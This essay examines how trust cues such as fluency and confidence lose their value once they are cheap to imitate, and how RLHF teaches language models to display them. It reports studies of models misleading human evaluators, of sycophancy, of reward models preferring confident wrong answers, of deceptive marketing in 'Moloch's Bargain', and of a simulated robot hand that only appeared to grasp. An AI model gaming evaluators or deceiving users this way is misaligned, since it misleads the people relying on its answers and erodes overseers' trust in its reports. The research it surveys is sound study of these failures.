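In 2012, Kimmo Eriksson showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two research papers, one of which included an extra sentence with an equation that made no sense in context. On average, they rated the research more highly when its abstract had the equation, but those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not.

Unlike fluency, this cue depends on who is reading. Weisberg's experts and Eriksson's scientists could tell that the additions were empty, which fits Kubsch's point that readers learn different standards for what good science looks like. But specialists are lay readers outside their own field. Adding an equation to everything will put off some mathematicians but may win the trust of nearly all other readers.

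### How people judge AI-written answers

Almost everything chatbots write is fluent and sounds expert. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this changes the reader's task. A search engine returns documents for the reader to compare, while a chatbot returns a single polished answer, so the reader can easily skip the comparison. They coin the word "epistemia" for the resulting feeling of knowing something without having evaluated it.

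They support this mainly by argument. They also claim that nothing inside a language model separates true continuations from false ones, which is hard to reconcile with Mason and Anand's finding that entropy partly predicts which questions a model can answer. But readers can't see the model's entropy, so the argument about readers doesn't depend on that claim.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People who saw the model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate, so they were treating length as a sign of knowledge. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence partly corrected these misjudgments, as people became better at telling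 right answers from wrong ones.

Shruthi Shekar and colleagues (2025) had 300 people rate answers to health questions, some from doctors and some from a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. The participants could not reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors', and they rated even the model's inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors'. They were lay readers with little medical knowledge to check the answers against, but flawed AI advice can mislead doctors too.

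### Language models as readers of surface cues

People increasingly use language models to read sources for them, and developers use models to grade other models' work, so the target of a deceptive display may be a machine. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) ran over a million trials to test how six models respond to impossible statistics.

Each trial showed the model a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as how many customers a company keeps. In the key trials, an analyst disagreed with everyone else. Sometimes the analyst gave only a number, sometimes a sensible method with valid statistics, and sometimes the same method with impossible statistics. For example, the analyst reported that a survey of 2,400 customers had put retention between 74.97 and 75.03 per cent. A sample of that size gives a range about three and a half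 percentage points wide, nearly 60 times the reported width.

Pradhan and Goley measured reliance on the analyst much as Sah and colleagues measured persuasiveness, on a scale from 0, where the model's estimate matched the average of the other sources, to 1, where it matched the analyst's. Adding impossible statistics to the method increased reliance about 74 per cent as much as adding valid ones did. When asked which source was most credible, the models chose the analyst with impossible statistics in 76 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with 7 to 36 per cent for an analyst who gave only a number.

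Most of the models could spot some of these flaws when they saw the claim alone and were told to review its statistics. Each model identified the impossible range for customer retention in at least 95 per cent of its reviews. No model identified the flaw in a marketing example in more than 23 per cent of reviews, so the models may have accepted those figures in the thread simply because they did not recognise the flaw. All six also criticised every valid claim under this instruction, so Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that named the specific flaw.

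The customer example qualifies the main result. Pradhan and Goley estimated each source's share of total influence on the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the analyst's share in the customer scenario was 66 per cent with valid statistics and 44 per cent with impossible ones, the same as with a method and no statistics. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 also gave the impossible statistics almost no extra weight, roughly as a careful reader would. The failure is clearest in the public health scenario, where the analyst reported an impossibly high correlation. Opus 4.5 caught this flaw in 96 per cent of its reviews, yet in the thread the analyst's share was 84 per cent with the impossible correlation and 75 per cent with a valid one.

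Sometimes a model noticed the problem and relied on the analyst anyway. In one trial, Sonnet 4.5 called the range suspicious in its written reasoning, then decided to give the analyst's figures significant weight. The internal activity of two open-weight models was consistent with this. Simple classifiers trained on that activity could separate valid from impossible figures when the model read the claim alone, but did little better than chance when it read the full thread. The style of the analyst's method remained easy to detect.

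Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist naming the exact statistical errors to look for. The table shows how much the models relied on the analyst with and without the checklist when no other source agreed.

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
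| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

They describe the outcome as blanket scepticism, because models that trusted the impossible figures less also trusted the valid ones less. That seems too harsh, since the checklist widened the gap between valid and impossible figures in all six models, most of all in Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 hardly lost any trust in the valid ones. But as Pradhan and Goley point out, whoever writes such a checklist has to know in advance which error to expect.

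Jargon alone had much less effect. When the analyst described a method that was technically impressive but wrong for the task, most models relied on the analyst little more than when no method was given. In this they behaved more like Weisberg's experts than her novices. To mislead them, a source had to describe a plausible method and attach precise numbers to it, which a deceiver can still do without knowing anything about the particular model or its user.

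Newer models differ widely in how much a source's record affects their choices. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence*, tested 13 models on scenarios in which two sources disagreed and one had the better record. They swapped the two records and measured how much each model's choices changed. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B both identified the more reliable source at least 99 per cent of the time, but the swap shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points and had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's.

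Irrelevant features of the presentation affected some models too. The order of the reports shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points but barely changed GPT-6 Sol's. When a trusted record settled the question, nearly all of the larger models answered correctly. Adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence to an organised list of the evidence also helped two of the Qwen models, which then gave a source's record 39 and 47 points more weight.

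## What makes a trust cue informative and how imitation empties it

Confidence, fluent prose and technical detail help a deceiver only because people have some reason to rely on them. In ordinary life, knowledgeable speakers tend to show these cues more than other speakers do. An imitator benefits from that difference but also reduces it. This limits what follows from the counter-argument's third premise, that an unreliable source can produce the cues with little effort. If enough unreliable sources do so, the cues no longer indicate reliability, and hearers who notice can stop responding to them.

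### How much a cue tells the hearer

Suppose that half of the sources a person meets are reliable, and that 90 per cent of the reliable ones sound sure of themselves, compared with 30 per cent of the unreliable ones. Out of 100 sources, 45 reliable and 15 unreliable ones will sound sure. If the hearer knows nothing else, she should put the chance that a sure-sounding source is reliable at 45 in 60, or 75 per cent. Before she heard the source, it was 50 per cent. In general, if $p$ is the share of sources that are reliable, and $r$ and $u$ are the rates at which reliable and unreliable sources show the cue,

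$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{cue}) = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,u}$$

The cue raises the hearer's estimate only if $r$ is greater than $u$. It isn't enough that nearly all reliable sources show it.

If the unreliable sources also learn to sound sure 90 per cent of the time, 45 of the 90 sources that sound sure are reliable, so the chance that a sure-sounding source is reliable falls back to 50 per cent. A hearer who has not noticed the change still puts it at 75 per cent, and so overtrusts these sources by 25 percentage points. She also undertrusts hesitant sources, because 5 of 10 are now reliable, compared with 5 of 40 before. Partial imitation does less damage. If the unreliable sources sound sure only 60 per cent of the time, a sure-sounding source is reliable 60 per cent of the time.

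The damage also depends on how many sources are reliable. *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013) argues, against Sperber and colleagues, that communication is reliable mainly because speakers are honest, and much less because hearers are vigilant. If 90 per cent of sources are reliable, the cue in the example raises the hearer's estimate only from 90 to about 96 per cent, so she loses little when it stops working.

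### What keeps unreliable sources from showing a cue

The economist Michael Spence gave the classic account of why imitation does not always happen. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), an employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be, but can see how much education the applicant has. In Spence's example, workers in Group I are worth 1 to the employer and workers in Group II are worth 2. An amount of education $y$ costs Group I workers $y$, in money and effort, and costs Group II workers only $y/2$. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ of education and 1 to everyone else. For the two groups to choose differently, education must not be worth it for Group I and must be worth it for Group II:

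$$2 - y^* < 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 - \tfrac{y^*}{2} > 1$$

Both conditions hold whenever $y^*$ lies between 1 and 2. If it is 1.5, a Group I worker would end up with 0.5 if he got the education and 1 if he didn't, so he doesn't get it. A Group II worker would end up with 1.25 if he got it, so he does. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is then correct, even though education in this example doesn't make anyone more productive.

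Now suppose a new kind of course lets Group I workers get the same education for $y/2$. They too would end up with 1.25, so everyone enrols and the employer can no longer tell the groups apart. Spence concludes that a signal separates people only if it costs the less productive ones more. He adds that applicants need not think of themselves as signalling, since they only have to respond to the wages on offer. Someone who takes the cheaper course can therefore mislead the employer without thinking of it as signalling.

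The threat of later punishment can keep a cue informative even when the cue is easy to show. A police siren is cheap and would get any driver through a traffic jam, but most drivers don't fit one because impersonating the police can mean jail. Reputation works similarly. Speakers who will meet their hearers again have more to lose by sounding sure, because hearers tend to penalise confidence that turns out to be misplaced. Spence wrote about job seekers because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, and he treats the cost of the signal as a substitute for one.

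In 2001, Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta applied this reasoning to trust. Nobody can observe honesty directly, so people look for features they believe go with it. A traveller in a departure lounge might ask a woman in a tweed jacket to watch his bag because she looks respectable. He then has to worry about both whether people who dress like that are generally honest and whether this woman is one of them or a thief copying how they dress.

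Taxi drivers in dangerous cities prefer to pick people up at well-lit corners, and passengers who understand this wait there. Robbers who pose as passengers learn to wait there too. They need to know what drivers in general look for, or just that waiting under a street lamp works. They don't need to know anything about the driver who stops.

How many people imitate a sign depends on how hard others look for imitators, which in turn depends on how many imitators there are. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) analyses this with a game-theoretic model and finds that the rate of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on what the mimics want. As a simplified example, suppose checking a stranger takes 1 unit of effort and catching a mimic is worth 20. Checking is then worthwhile only when more than one stranger in 20 is a mimic. Above that rate, people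 check more and mimics give up, until mimics are so rare that people stop checking and mimicry rises again. The rate therefore settles near one in 20, even if mimics have a great deal to gain. If catching a mimic were worth only 2, it would settle near one in two.

By this reasoning, imitation should be most common where no single claim matters much to the hearer, as with casual questions to a chatbot. But the reasoning assumes that mimics lose something when they are caught. A language model loses nothing when a reader spots a false answer, unless its developers hear about it and change its training.

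### Why fluency from an AI model means less

In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, Maynard (2026) proposes the term "honest non-signals" for cues that are real but uninformative. A language model really is fluent and helpful, because its developers trained it to be. In a person, fluent speech on a difficult subject usually takes organised knowledge, and patient help takes time that the helper could have spent on something else. A language model needs almost nothing extra to be fluent and helpful, whether its answer is right or wrong. In Spence's terms, the difference in signalling cost that made the cues informative has gone.

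People already discount some signals that are easy to produce, such as an advertiser's claim to sell the best coffee in town. Maynard gives several reasons why they might not do the same with AI. Everyone knows that boasting is easy, but a well-organised answer to a technical question looks as if it took effort. The advertiser plainly wants to sell something, while a chatbot has no obvious stake in being believed, although the company behind it may. A chatbot also responds to the particular question, unlike an advertisement that is the same for everyone, and people take this as a sign of attention.

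The last of these reasons is compatible with a generic display, because a model can answer a particular question without knowing about the person who asked it. It can give a hundred people different answers, all equally attentive in tone, based only on their questions, while showing all of them the same trust cues.

Maynard sets several limits on his proposal. He expects the effect to be weaker when:

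- someone has warned users that the system may mislead them
- users are deliberating over a decision with high stakes
- users have repeatedly found clear errors in its answers
- users know the subject well
- users are comparing the answer with other sources.

He also leaves aside systems deliberately set up to manipulate people. Nobody has tested his account directly, and he describes it as "hypothesis-generating rather than hypothesis-confirming". The experiments on confidence and fluency make parts of it plausible, especially his expectations about expertise and feedback on errors.

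Maynard's speculation that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable is less well supported. He suggests that they use AI more, trust themselves to notice mistakes and are better at finding reasons for what they already believe. This fits Price and Stone's hint that students who enjoy effortful thinking leaned towards the overconfident adviser. But Maynard also notes that experience might teach such users when to be sceptical.

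### The loss of reputation and interests as anchors

Kubsch accepts Mercier's view that people are hard to deceive, but only where the speaker is human. A person who sounds sure has a reputation to lose, has interests the hearer can take into account, and faces consequences over time for claims that turn out to be wrong. Kubsch calls these the anchors of the cues. A model trained on what readers prefer learns to sound like a trustworthy speaker without the accountability that made sounding that way informative. So people's vigilance can work as it always has and still mislead them.

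Readers normally consider who is making a claim and where it came from, not just how it is presented. With a chatbot they often can't find out much about either, because an answer draws on more sources than the model can name. Citations identify some of those sources, but an invented reference looks exactly like a real one. Kubsch cites a check of research proposals that a leading model had drafted without access to the literature, in which 44.5 per cent of the references were fabricated.

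Kubsch thinks readers imagine a speaker based on the tone of the answer and their own ideas about who has authority in science. A reader who thinks of science as technical and settled imagines an expert he has no business questioning. Someone whose community scientists have harmed may imagine a speaker who deserves suspicion, and reject a correct answer because it sounds scientific. Neither reader has evaluated the claim, and their different reactions are a further reason to doubt that everyone reads these cues alike.

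The argument goes a little too far in treating the anchors as gone. Companies that sell AI models have reputations, and users can learn that a particular model is good at arithmetic or bad at references. Kubsch's narrower point, that the model has no reputation at stake in any one claim, still holds. A company may lose customers if its model is often wrong, but that doesn't make the model sound less sure in the particular answers that are wrong.

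### How AI devalued the written job application

Hiring on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs such as building a web page, is a measured case of a cue losing its value. Applicants name a price and write a short proposal. Anaïs Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that an employer may receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable.

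In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to 2024. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how well each was tailored to the job, such as whether the applicant had read the details and understood the goal. The rest of the score covered general qualities such as clear English, a professional tone and relevant experience. They also used click records to estimate how long each applicant spent on the job post and the proposal.

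Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, applicants who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating if hired. Employers could see the tailoring but not the time spent. Tailoring a proposal better by one standard deviation improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers paid no detectable premium for general qualities such as good English and a professional tone. Applicants could copy these from one application to the next, so they were little evidence of the effort put into any particular one.

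In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that writes a proposal from the job description and the applicant's profile. Proposals written with the tool scored 11.88 on average, compared with 5.16 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among the proposals written with the tool, those that applicants spent longer on scored lower.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut worth as much as a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
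| Change in the chance of a five-star finish for each extra point | +1.7 percentage points | No detectable change |

The scores varied more than before, but the differences no longer predicted who would do good work. Time spent still did, so applicants differed as they always had, but their proposals no longer showed it. The later figure for five-star finishes is based on only 1,659 hired workers, and its margin of error allows a link up to about a third as strong as the old one. Even so, employers seem to have kept paying for the cue after it had lost most or all of its value, as the hearer does in the arithmetic example.

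The tool needed no information about the employers beyond the job post, which every applicant had, and it applied the same procedure to each post. A tailored proposal used to show that someone had paid attention to that particular job, but once the tool was available, it could also come from someone who had clicked a button.

Making writing easier need not have this effect. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can either flatten the differences between people or make them clearer, depending on conditions. If able applicants get more out of the tool than others do, their lead grows and the cue becomes more informative. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found the opposite on Freelancer.com, where applicants who had previously written poorly tailored letters improved the most when they got access to the tool.

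### What hearers gain and lose by discounting the cue

A hearer who realises that a cue has lost its value can ignore it. In the earlier example of 100 sources, suppose she gains 1 by trusting a reliable source and loses 2 by trusting an unreliable one. She then gains on average by trusting a source only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be reliable.

| | Reliable sources trusted | Unreliable sources trusted | Net result |
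|---|---|---|---|
| The cue is informative and she follows it | 45 | 15 | +15 |
| Unreliable sources imitate it and she still follows it | 45 | 45 | −45 |
| Unreliable sources imitate it and she ignores it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By ignoring the cue, she avoids a loss of 45 but doesn't get back the 15 she used to gain. The 45 reliable sources she once listened to also lose their audience.

Employers on Freelancer.com gave less weight to tailored letters after the new tool arrived. Cui and colleagues compared more than five million applications from several months before and after its arrival. The link between how closely a letter matched the job post and whether the employer contacted the applicant weakened by 52 per cent, starting in the first month. The drop was about 51 per cent among employers who had hired on the site before and 29 per cent among those who had not. Employers could not see who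 had used the tool, but newcomers may have noticed how many polished letters they were getting, or heard about AI elsewhere.

The link also weakened for letters written without the tool, falling by 36 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for letters written with it. The larger fall suggests that employers could sometimes recognise AI writing. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on high-quality human-written letters. This helps able applicants only if recruiters can identify those letters.

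When deciding whom to contact, employers also gave 22 per cent more weight to an applicant's record on the site, which is harder to fake than a letter. The share of jobs that led to a hire and the share that workers completed did not change noticeably, so the record may have made up for some of the information employers no longer got from the letters. But the record does not help a good worker who has just joined the site.

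Galdin and Silbert are more pessimistic about this substitute. They estimated that what employers can see about applicants, including reputation, explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. When they simulated a market in which proposals carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. More able workers tended to charge more, so they did badly once price mattered most. The simulation relies on a model of the market before ChatGPT and removes the signal completely, while real employers still gave proposals some weight, so it is best read as an estimate of what employers and able workers stand to lose.

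It is less certain that people will learn to discount AI models' fluency in the same way. Maynard points out that much of human vigilance is learned, and that people became sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century. But employers eventually find out whether the web page works, while many chatbot users get no such feedback. Discounting everything doesn't solve the problem either, as with the reader who rejects a correct answer because it sounds scientific. Kubsch advises checking the claim elsewhere, which takes time and sometimes expertise, or leaving the question open.

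A track record is also less useful for judging a chatbot's answers than for choosing between freelancers. Employers can identify a bad freelancer from their record. But if a chatbot is right nine times in ten, its record doesn't show which answers are wrong, and the wrong ones will be as fluent as the rest.

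## How an optimizer learns trust cues from pooled feedback

A chatbot's wrong answers can sound as good as its right ones even if nobody set out to make them persuasive. The explanation, according to the counter-argument's fourth premise, is that feedback pooled over many people is enough to teach an optimizer which cues work. Evolution also works on pooled feedback, and it has produced convincing deceivers that have no mind.

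### Orchids that deceive insects

Most flowering plants reward the insects that pollinate them, usually with nectar or pollen. About a third of orchid species, between 6,500 and 8,000, offer no reward, according to *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)*. Most of these attract hungry insects by imitating the general signals of flowers that contain food.

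Natural selection can build up such an imitation in small steps. In any generation, the flowers of a species differ a little in colour, shape and scent. The plants that insects visit most tend to leave the most seeds, and their seedlings inherit whatever drew the insects, so those features become more common. The number of seeds reflects many visits added together, and the seeds carry no information about any particular bee. The flower shows the same signals to every insect that passes, which makes it a close natural parallel to a generic display.

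Other orchids attract a much narrower range of pollinators. *Pyrazines Attract Catocheilus Thynnine Wasps* describes how Australian hammer orchids exploit the mating habits of thynnine wasps. The females live mostly underground and come up to perch on low plants, where they release a sex pheromone. Males patrol for the scent and carry off the female they find. The orchid has a hinged petal about the size of a female and gives off chemicals that mimic her pheromone. When a male tries to mate with the petal, he pollinates the orchid. Scent is usually the main lure in this kind of deception, and *Pollination by sexual deception via pro‐pheromone mimicry?* reports that field tests of synthetic scents have confirmed its role for a growing number of orchids.

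The hammer orchid fits its target very closely, but the target is a species. Nothing in the flower distinguishes one male from another.

Selection needs some variation to start from. Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008), in *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, found at least traces of alkenes in 18 of the 20 orchid species they examined, from ten genera. Alkenes are often the main compounds that attract male bees to the orchid genus *Ophrys*. They conclude that the ancestors of *Ophrys* made alkenes before any of them deceived bees this way, so selection could strengthen an existing scent.

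A male bee that has tried to mate with *Ophrys* flowers usually loses interest within a few minutes, and *Functional Significance of Labellum Pattern Variation in a Sexually Deceptive Orchid* reports evidence that males learn the patterns of individual flowers. But a male only has to make the mistake twice to pollinate an orchid, once to pick up pollen and once to deliver it to another flower.

### How the average score selects

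The same loop can run on human approval:

1. The optimizer produces outputs that differ from one another.
2. Many people approve or reject them.
3. Their responses combine into a score for each output.
4. The optimizer makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more common, and the loop starts again.

Suppose that people rate answers partly on quality, $Q$, and partly on how strongly the answers display trust cues, $D$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean rating is

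$$R = 0.6\,Q + 0.4\,D$$

so people care more about quality than about display. But display is easier to improve. A unit of effort adds 0.1 to quality or 0.5 to display, which raises the mean rating by 0.06 or 0.20. An optimizer that follows the rating will put its effort into display until display reaches its maximum, and only then turn to quality. The table follows one that starts with middling quality and no display.

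| Units of effort spent | Quality | Display | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.88 |

After two units, the rating has more than doubled but the answers are no better. An optimizer that put all five units into quality would produce perfect answers with a rating of only 0.60. Given the effort each improvement takes, people would have to give quality more than five-sixths of the weight before the optimizer put its first unit there. The loop does eventually improve quality, so training on ratings can make answers both better and more misleading about how good they are.

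No individual appears in this calculation. Suppose the raters differ, and that rater $i$ gives quality a weight $a_i$ and display a weight $b_i$. The mean rating depends only on the average weights:

$$R = \bar{a}\,Q + \bar{b}\,D$$

An average weight of 0.4 on displaying a trust cue could come from raters who all give it 0.4, or from two-thirds who give it 0.7 and a third who find it off-putting and give it −0.2. The optimizer does the same thing in both cases, without needing to identify who dislikes the cue, and in the second it annoys a third of its audience.

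Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for language models. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer has some feature, such as a confident tone, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $r$ be the answer's score from the reward model, and let $\beta$ stand for how hard training pushes towards high scores. In the idealised case, training gives each possible answer a weight of $e^{\beta r}$, and the share of answers with the feature changes by

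$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

where the covariance and the average are over the answers that the model gave to that prompt before training. The feature spreads if the answers that have it tend to carry more weight. It doesn't matter why they do. The geneticist George Price published an equation of the same form in 1970 for natural selection, with number of offspring as the weight, so the formula covers the orchids as well.

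For example, suppose that 20 per cent of a model's answers sound confident, and that these score one point higher than otherwise equal answers. Training raises the confident share to about 40 per cent with $\beta = 1$, 65 per cent with $\beta = 2$, and 93 per cent with $\beta = 4$. If no answer sounded confident to begin with, the share would stay at zero, just as selection could not have strengthened a scent that no orchid made. Language models learn from a wide range of human writing, so they probably already produce all the usual trust cues.

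Shapira and colleagues attribute any bias in the reward model's scores to the people who gave the feedback. They apply the formula to sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's stated false belief. Across the models and data sets they tested, the reward often favoured agreement, and this predicted whether training would make the model more sycophantic. Here pooled feedback teaches the model a single rule, to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, so it gives different answers to different users.

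Selection has the same effect without any training. In a method called best-of-N, a developer has the model write several answers and shows the user only the one with the highest score. If the model writes a polished answer a fifth of the time, and polished answers always outscore the others, the user sees a polished answer 59 per cent of the time when the model writes four answers and 97 per cent when it writes 16. An auditor who tests several models and rejects some also selects in this way.

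### The robot hand that only appeared to grasp

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a well-known early paper that brought human feedback to modern machine learning, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's comparisons of video clips. Contractors watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, as in RLHF for language models. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

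The data did not identify who made each choice, so differences between contractors could enter the reward model only as noise. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects but instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it seemed to be holding the object in the video. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

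The program earned approval by putting the hand in front of the object, which was presumably easier than closing the fingers around it. The trick depended on where the camera was, and it would have worked on almost anyone who watched the video. The program didn't need to represent an evaluator or even a camera. The white lines made the trick fail by giving people a better view, which in the worked example corresponds to putting less weight on display and more on quality.

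### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in language models. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Both tasks have known solutions, so Wen and colleagues could compare what people approved with what was correct.

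They trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of arguments about similar passages, and once with a reward model that had learned from ChatbotArena, a public website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train on. Instead, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs by running two or three simple tests.

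They then hired 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew the programming language. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. The evaluators judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. The last column of the table covers only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

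| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before. In each of the three settings, between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators made more errors after training, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. The ChatbotArena setting is the most relevant to the counter-argument because its feedback came from strangers choosing between chatbots on any subject they liked. What the model learned from those people worked on evaluators who had never met them.

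The trained models used familiar trust cues. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed its mistakes. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it had always made up became more convincing. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of its fabricated statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests, including tests not used in training. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

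Later work disputes how far this result applies to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading model received only the start of each passage during training. In roughly 86 to 88 per cent of cases, that part did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the passage. They repeated the ChatbotArena version with a newer model that could read the whole passage, and gave the passage to the reward model too. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas the original model had stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance.

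The replication covered only one of the three settings and didn't test people. When it used the shortened passages again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original result may therefore depend on details that neither team has isolated. In the programming task, the original code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, says it would be somewhat surprising if such flaws explained most of the programming result.

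That version also includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say cutting long texts is common in training, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters often can't check a long source in the time they have. Their original paper presented the setup as standard practice and didn't mention the shortened passages, so the complaint that it misled readers on this point seems fair.

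The dispute fits the worked example quite well. A model that can't see the passage gains nothing by trying to be right, and a reward model that can't see it can't reward being right, so training can improve only how trustworthy the answers look. When both can read the passage, giving better answers becomes the easier way to get a high score. Wen's experiment is therefore good evidence about feedback from people who can't check answers, but poor evidence about how often training relies on such feedback. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. They say this has happened in deployed systems trained on feedback from users, who may be less careful than paid raters.

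El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences of customers, voters and social media users. In the sales setting, sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent. In the election setting, vote share rose by 4.9 per cent and disinformation by 22.3 per cent. Deception increased even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. Because the audiences were simulated, the results are better evidence of how competition for approval changes the messages than of how many real people would believe them.

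### Why training favours confident answers

Chatbots have often sounded sure when they should not have. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) cites a March 2025 test by the Columbia Journalism Review in which chatbots had to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67 per cent of the time, used phrases such as "it's possible" in 7.5 per cent of its answers and never declined to answer.

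Reward models are one reason optimizers learn trust cues. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on the same short answers in two forms, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model would rank a direct right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. All five models scored wrong answers higher when they were direct. Their accuracy at picking the right answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the right answer was hedged. Training towards such scores would strip the hedges from right and wrong answers alike, so readers could no longer use a confident tone to judge whether an answer is right.

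Fein and colleagues partly corrected reward models' general preference for direct answers over hedged ones. They took the average difference between a model's internal activity on hedged and direct answers as a direction, and removed that direction from the activity before the model gave its score. Each model then scored the direct form higher on questions where it had ranked the right answer first, and the hedged form higher where it had not. So the models had some information about which questions they could judge, but the general preference for directness had masked it.

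Such repairs have limits. Developers have tried to stop reward models from favouring long answers, but Fein and colleagues found that several recent models now sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a long right one. Removing a single direction also didn't work well for sycophancy. And developers can't remove a bias until someone notices it, a weakness shared by Pradhan and Goley's checklist for bad statistics.

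Training can favour confident answers even with no human raters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who thinks her best guess has a 30 per cent chance of being right expects 0.3 points from writing it down and none from leaving a blank. However unsure she is, guessing can't lower her score. Nine of the ten popular language model tests examined in the paper marked answers this way. The tenth gave some credit for admitting ignorance, though possibly less than for a passable answer that included a made-up claim.

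Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first admits that it doesn't know the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets 10 right and 30 confidently wrong, and scores 70. A developer who chooses the model with the higher score will choose the second.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how sure it should be before answering. For a threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If $p$ is the chance that the answer is right, answering is worthwhile only when

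$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. At a threshold of 90 per cent, each error costs nine points. The cautious model would still score 60, and the guesser would score 70 − 270, or −200.

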